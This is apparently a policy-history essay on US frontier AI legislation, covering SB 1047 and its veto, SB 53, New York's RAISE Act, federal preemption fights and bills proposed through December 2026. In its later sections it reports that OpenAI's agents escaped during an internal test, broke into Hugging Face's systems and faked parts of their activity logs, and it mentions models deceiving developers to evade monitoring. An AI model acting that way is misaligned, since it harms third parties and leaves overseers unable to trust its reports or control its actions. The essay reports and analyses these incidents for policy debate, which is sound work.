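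Wiener's outline was close to a scaling policy with the force of law. Companies would tell the state which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if they found them. A reviewing body would check these plans, and companies that failed to take proper precautions would be liable for any resulting harm. Cloud providers would have to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. Paul Christiano, whose research group advised on the bill, said the bill could hold developers accountable "without meaningfully slowing down innovation".

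Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on February 7, 2024. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. In Sacramento, unlike in Washington, advocates had both bill text and a legislator to introduce it.

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Legislators then amended the bill five times between early June and late August, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Wiener's office announced the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, while later tallies give 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

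### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from inflation adjustments. Startups would therefore stay exempt even if computing became much cheaper.

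The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

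A developer had to do several things before it started training:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- make sure it could promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down

The developer also had to follow the protocol and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

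Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. Employees could warn the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law, and developers would have to set up an anonymous channel for internal complaints.

The bill let developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, without requiring a state license. But if something went wrong, the attorney general could sue, and a court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

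### What the August amendments changed

Wiener softened the bill considerably in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Before August | After the amendments |
| --- | --- |
| A new Frontier Model Division oversaw developers | An existing agency took over three of its duties, under a nine-member board |
| The state could seek civil penalties for violations that had done no harm | Civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
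| Developers gave "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | Developers took "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| False statements about compliance could count as perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Developers specified their tests before training | Developers recorded their tests before release |
| The bill named deletion of a model as a possible court remedy | It left remedies to more general rules on court orders |

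The amendments strengthened the bill in a few places. They required developers to publish their protocols instead of only sending them to the state, and they required auditors to follow binding rules. But they also limited civil penalties, which was a large concession. A company that skipped its safety tests could avoid a fine if no harm resulted, although a court could still order it to run them.

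Anthropic had asked for some of these changes. Fortune (2024) reported that in August Dario Amodei told Newsom the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its possible harms, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement. Most opponents still opposed the bill. The newsletter From the New World wrote that it had gone from "nuking silicon valley thrice, to only nuking it twice", and argued that a sincere author would have made the changes in April.

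### Who opposed the bill, and why

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill from early on. So did Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, as did several unions and many actors. AI researchers split, with Andrew Ng and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li among the critics.

The most serious objection concerned open models. Anyone can train away the safeguards of a model with public weights, but SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for altered copies unless someone else spent more than $10 million on retraining. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee that altered copies would stay safe. OpenAI said that a model's behavior began to change after retraining on as few as 50 examples, and the committee estimated that 100 examples would contain roughly 200,000 tokens,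 or pieces of text. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

The bill's sponsors replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could still publish a model if it tested the model and reasonably concluded that it was safe. The shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. But before publishing a very capable model, a company would have had to show that it was reasonably safe even after other people tampered with it. That might have prevented the release of some open models, and supporters could reasonably have said that this was the bill's purpose.

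The argument about startups was weaker. A typical startup can't spend $100 million on one training run, and the bill would have put almost no duties on firms that built products with other companies' models. Founders who relied on Meta's free models had a better reason to worry, since Meta might have become more cautious about releasing them.

Opponents also said that AI safety was a job for the federal government. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. Wiener told KQED that he would love a single federal law, but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

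Eight Democratic members of Congress from California then intervened against the bill. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called this unusual. The members thought the science of testing models was too young and the bill would hurt open models. Nancy Pelosi opposed it in a separate statement. Their opposition gave a Democratic governor good reason to think a veto would not damage him within his party.

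### The opponents write their own bill

Some opponents of SB 1047 wanted to stop other states from passing similar laws. Dean Ball, who later advised Trump, and two other critics drafted a federal bill to override such laws. From the New World presented the bill as a way to protect open research and publishing.

The draft said courts should presume that a user who misused a model to hurt another person was responsible. If the user could show that the model had failed, the developer might bear some or all of the blame. States could still regulate fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in industries such as medicine. Leaving these areas to the states was partly tactical, because established industries liked their existing state rules and would have fought to keep them.

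A presumption about users makes sense for a chatbot that does what someone asks, but it helps much less when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. The drafters acknowledged that agents would raise different liability questions.

They also admitted that their side published "a lot more evidence than policy". Green-Lowe later made the same complaint about safety advocates. The opponents' draft did no better in Congress than the safety advocates' draft had, but in 2025 Republicans took up the idea of overriding state AI laws.

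### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that it regulated models by how expensive they were instead of how dangerous they were. He argued that a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it treated risky and trivial uses of a large model the same.

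Newsom had a point about small models. A program that designs proteins can help someone make a biological weapon even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, which is why Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. His other complaint doesn't apply well to this bill. A company has to decide how to protect a general-purpose model before it knows what customers will do with it, and someone who steals the model can use it in ways the company doesn't allow.

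Newsom rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

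The same day, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop safeguards. They included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended that the state let companies design their own precautions but require them to disclose what they were doing, so that others could check it.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report. The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

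SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it.

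New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes wrote it. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

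| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
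| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, without contractors | None of its own |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
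| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework under SB 53, and the leading developers would hardly notice it. But SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because the state can fine a company for failing to publish a required report even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the final version of SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat.

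SB 53 also makes some voluntary commitments binding. A company can choose what to promise in its framework, but California can punish it for breaking a promise that is still in there. The company can weaken the framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it does nothing about dangerous models from small companies. But it places a lighter burden on large companies. That suggests SB 1047's audits, liability and ban on unreasonable risk mattered more to him, or to the people lobbying him, than the flaw he emphasized in his veto message.

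### The first tests of the law

California officials said that the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test in the summer of 2026, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. This is probably because legislators narrowed the bill in 2025, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. An independent investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

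Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill would have required developers to report incidents in which a model acted on its own or important controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the incident increased that risk. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would not have applied to a model that a company was only training or testing. But before training began, OpenAI would have had to put in place protections for the model and a way to shut it down, and an auditor would have checked both.

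In August, OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking the existing law. OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company had not published them for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

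California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal doctrine, so California could have brought that part of the case even if no AI safety bill had passed.

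Other states have started to restore some of what California removed. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that requires large AI companies to have safety frameworks and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July and said that Congress and the president had not done the same because many of them were "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. In September Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent AI auditors in California.

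Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They think California still needs better incident reports, stronger testing organizations and a plan for AI that automates AI research. The Hugging Face case supports them on incident reports, because SB 53 did not require a report on it even though it was one of the most alarming incidents so far.

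### Was the year 2023 wasted, then?

People who think the movement squandered its 2023 opening can point to how quickly SB 1047 moved. It went from an outline to the governor's desk in less than a year, backed by a committed state senator, Scott Wiener, and a few small advocacy groups. If advocates had given Wiener a finished bill in the spring of 2023, he might have got it through the legislature that year by inserting it into a bill already under way. Newsom would then have had to decide before most of the opposition had organized.

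But Wiener published his outline in September 2023 after consulting safety researchers, so the advocates who met with him did use the opening. Passing a bill was also much easier in California than in Congress, since Democrats dominated the legislature and a bill needed only a simple majority in each chamber. The quick passage of SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence about whether a federal licensing bill would have passed, but it is a good reason to ask why the movement put so much of its early effort into Washington.

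Defenders of the movement see the veto as proof that preparation wasn't enough. By August 2024 advocates had a detailed bill, an experienced legislator, famous scientists, unions, actors and lukewarm support from a leading AI company. They still lost to an industry with better access to the governor. New York fits this pattern too, since its legislature passed a strong bill and the governor insisted on a weaker one.

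This view makes the defeat sound more inevitable than it was. The decision was Newsom's alone, and he took a month to make it. The legislature could have overridden him with two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was about five short in the Assembly, and California legislators had not overridden any governor since around 1980. Earlier efforts to persuade the Assembly or Newsom's allies in Congress might have changed the result. The industry's power also doesn't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 over OpenAI's opposition.

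Leicht and others who think advocates pushed too early can explain that better. Wiener's SB 1047, which included liability, audits and a ban on unreasonable risk, was vetoed, but his later bill, which mainly required disclosure, became law. On this view, a more modest bill could have passed in 2024, a year earlier, and made fewer enemies.

That is plausible, but the August amendments are evidence against it. Wiener made large concessions and hardly any opponents changed sides, so it isn't clear that a transparency bill would have satisfied them that year. The failed bill may also have helped the later one. Newsom agreed that the state had to act and appointed experts to say how, which made it awkward for him to veto a bill that followed their advice.

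Advocates also lost less time than the dates suggest. SB 1047's main civil penalties would have applied only to violations from January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. SB 1047's other duties would have started a year earlier, but the weaker requirements were a bigger loss than the delay. When OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026, SB 53 was in force, but it did not require audits or a shutdown capability, and its reporting rule did not cover the escape.

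## What does federal policy since 2025 show?

By December 2026 Congress had still passed no law on frontier models, even though AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for rules, and advocates had bill text, allies and money. This weakens the claim that advocates could easily have won a law in 2023. But Trump was much more hostile to regulation than Biden had been, so 2026 is an imperfect test. And when the public became alarmed again, members of Congress produced strong bills within months.

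### What outlasted Biden's order

Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have required developers to report to it every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress.

The main number in Biden's executive order, a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, survived. California adopted it, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows the same figure in a House bill from July 2026.

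The US AI Safety Institute also survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to national security and industry standards. Leicht had hoped that such institutes would last longer than binding rules, and he was roughly right. But Congress had never written the institute into law, so the new administration could change its purpose without legislation.

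### Ninety-nine votes to one

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not block it on their own. Ted Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI.

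Republican governors, state attorneys general, child safety groups, musicians and safety advocates objected to the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

Senators disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted for removal, since he had already lost. Many senators also wanted to protect state laws on deepfakes or children's safety and may not have thought about frontier models. Still, the vote mattered for frontier AI, because Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and a ban might have made that law unenforceable.

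The vote is also the best evidence that a broad alliance, the kind critics wanted in 2023, can win in Congress. But this alliance only had to block a proposal, which is much easier than passing a law.

Supporters of preemption failed again that winter when they tried to add it to the annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't override a state law by itself.

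### Thirty days' notice

The administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them widely. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The order also asked companies to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access, and directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

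Unlike Biden's reporting duty, Trump's order asked for access to the models themselves, but it required nothing from the companies.

The administration finished its testing framework in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents. The administration had still not published it by mid-October.

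In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same month he issued an order on superintelligence, and AI companies joined an accord with the White House that endorsed placing outside evaluators inside companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

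### How a voluntary review can bind

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. Officially, a company could ignore the review and release its model, but in practice it would have several reasons not to.

The federal government is a large customer, decides which chips and models companies may export, and can open investigations. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Even if he threatens no one in particular, executives can see that defying the White House could hurt their companies.

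A company also loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on without it. A review that every leading developer accepts reduces that problem, even if no law requires it. And if a company writes the federal review into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California can fine it for skipping the review.

A statute would add several things that this arrangement lacks:

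- **Published rules.** Conner asked which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed them.
- **A right of appeal.** A company that thinks officials are delaying its model unfairly has no permit decision to challenge in court. Officials could also quietly treat a favored company more gently than its rivals.
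- **A duty to act on the results.** Asking for 30 days of access doesn't settle what should happen if testers find something dangerous on day 29.
- **Permanence.** The next president can end the scheme on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's.

Howard warned in 2023 that established companies would capture a licensing board. That danger is greater when the board's rules are secret and no legislature has set limits on it.

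The scheme complicates both sides of the argument about 2023. A Republican president who opposed regulation created something close to licensing without any bill from the safety movement. A frightening demonstration of what a model could do seems to have moved him more than any argument had. But without a law, advocates again depended on what one president wanted.

### Two years from licensing to testing

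Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a frontier AI bill in September 2025, two years after publishing their licensing framework. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing program in the Energy Department. A company that released a model without taking part could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require the department to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, but it would not create the licensing system the senators had outlined in 2023. According to the text on congress.wiki, officials would have to base the plan on their test results, including signs that models scheme, copy themselves or automate AI development.

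So even with two more years and professional drafters, the senators left the hardest decisions for later. That suggests a draft from advocates alone would not have solved the problem in 2023. In September 2026, Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

### Trahan, Obernolte and the price of preemption

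Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

Their June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, took much of its frontier section from the state laws. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and much the same definition of a catastrophe. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, whereas California's is $1 million per violation. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws on the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used the models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*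 (2026) explained.

Safety groups disliked the bargain. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The House Democrats' commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House was also skeptical of strict requirements, so the draft had opponents on both sides.

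The draft would have improved on state law in at least one way. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that companies would have had to report some serious incidents even if nobody had been harmed. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which fell outside SB 53. But the draft's list of incidents left out cases where models deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

News of the hack broke in July, while the two representatives were revising their text. On July 23 they introduced the frontier section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, noted that this had taken only seven weeks. The bill would have put a new under secretary in charge of the system, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticized it for letting the commerce secretary choose this person without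 a Senate vote.

The same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran unveiled a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Why Congress stalled in September

Pressure on Congress grew over the summer. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office described a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response. House committees approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

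Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a legal duty to design their models to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block an unsafe release unless a federal court disagreed. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

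On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was still pushing for a kill switch that companies would control themselves, because he thought any larger AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably after it.

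Republican leaders gave different reasons for waiting. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, cited the crowded schedule. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would give China the lead and said AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Johnson's remark is better evidence than anything from 2023 that American politicians use voluntary restraint as a reason not to legislate. It doesn't show that advocates' support for voluntary commitments in 2023 caused this, since Johnson also thought the industry's warnings were overstated. Other Republicans saw voluntary measures as a first step. Tillis, for example, wanted companies to design their own rules and Congress to write some of them into law.

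Advocates had a broad alliance by then. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They shared a specific request, which the movement had lacked in 2023, but they did not get a vote that fall.

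In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, one of the movement's richest allies, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would forestall stronger regulation. Having a draft bill ready helps whoever wrote it, and a well-funded company can write one at least as easily as a nonprofit can.

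### The three bills of December

After the Democrats' midterm victory, three stronger proposals were under consideration. Hashim and colleagues call the first two in the table the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
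| Status on December 5, 2026 | Discussion draft, released December 2 | Senate bill, which Schiff announced he was introducing on December 3 | Trahan has released the revision; Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
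| Power to block a release | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, because every advanced model needs approval | Yes, for dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley supported in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing. FRONTIER requires the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

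SAFE AI would go furthest. It would have the government set safety standards and test models even before companies used them internally, which would cover systems like the OpenAI agents that escaped during an internal test. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require people to oversee the work, so it could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

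The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of SAFE AI's other rules would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, but it would need many more Republicans to pass.

Any of these bills that has not become law by January 3, 2027, will expire with this Congress, though sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

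### Does 2026 show that 2023 was hopeless?

In 2026, advocates had most of what critics say they lacked in 2023, and the danger was much easier to see. If Congress passed nothing in 2026, it probably wouldn't have passed anything in 2023, when AI was weaker and advocates were less prepared.

How strong this argument is depends on what the critics were claiming. Suppose someone started out giving equal weight to two views. On the first, Congress won't pass a frontier law whatever advocates do. On the second, a well-prepared campaign has a 10 percent chance of success each year. After one failed year, the probability of the first view rises only slightly:

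0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

If the second view had given advocates a 60 percent chance, the same failure would matter much more:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

These numbers are made up, but they show why the events of 2026 are evidence against critics who think victory was likely, and hardly any evidence against those who think preparation would have raised the chance of victory by a few percentage points.

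The two years also differed in ways that help the critics.

| | 2023 | 2026, before the new Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President | Biden, who said AI would require new laws | Trump, who opposed new restrictions by Congress |
| Control of Congress | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Republicans controlled both |
| Frontier bills | No complete text for licensing | Several, some with sponsors from both parties |
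| State frontier laws | None | California, New York and Illinois |
| AI agents breaking into other companies' systems | No known cases | Several |
| Organized opposition to regulation | Growing, but with no large AI super PAC | Experienced and well funded |

Biden would probably have signed a frontier AI bill, so in 2023 advocates only needed to get one through Congress. In 2026 they would also have needed to persuade Trump. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later active opposition to state regulation.

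Preemption also made a federal bill harder to pass. In 2026 Congress had to decide what any such bill would do to existing state laws. Many Republicans and companies wanted to override them, while many Democrats and safety groups would not give them up for weak federal rules. A frontier bill in 2023 could have avoided most of that fight because there were no state frontier laws to protect.

None of this means a law was likely in 2023, since it would still have had to pass a Republican House. But what Congress did in 2026 is better evidence of how it behaves under Trump than of what it would have done under Biden.

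### How quickly the next chance came

Mythos and the Hugging Face hack brought attention back after about three years. Advocates didn't cause either event and could only affect what Congress had before it at the time.

Drafting went much better in 2026. Romney and his colleagues had needed eight months to turn their framework into a bill in 2024, while Trahan and Obernolte needed seven weeks to turn their draft into one. They could introduce it while the hack was still in the news because they had started before the hack. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published an outline of SAFE AI on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the full draft followed 13 days later. Beyer said the sponsors were already seeking comments on the legislative text in November, so the drafting took longer than 13 days, but they were clearly ready.

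Much of the preparation came from earlier attempts, including failed ones. The 2026 drafters could start with Biden's threshold and California's definitions, which nobody had in the spring of 2023. They could also propose things that had recently seemed extreme. The Center for AI Policy's model bill included emergency powers to halt AI development, and in 2024 Chilson called the bill authoritarian. Two years later a Utah Republican put her name to a bill with emergency powers over dangerous models. Its sponsors may never have read the earlier bill, but the idea had become much easier to support.

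A second chance doesn't fully make up for missing the first, though. If Congress had passed a law in early 2024 with the same 18-month delay as SAFE AI, its main rules would have taken effect in the second half of 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
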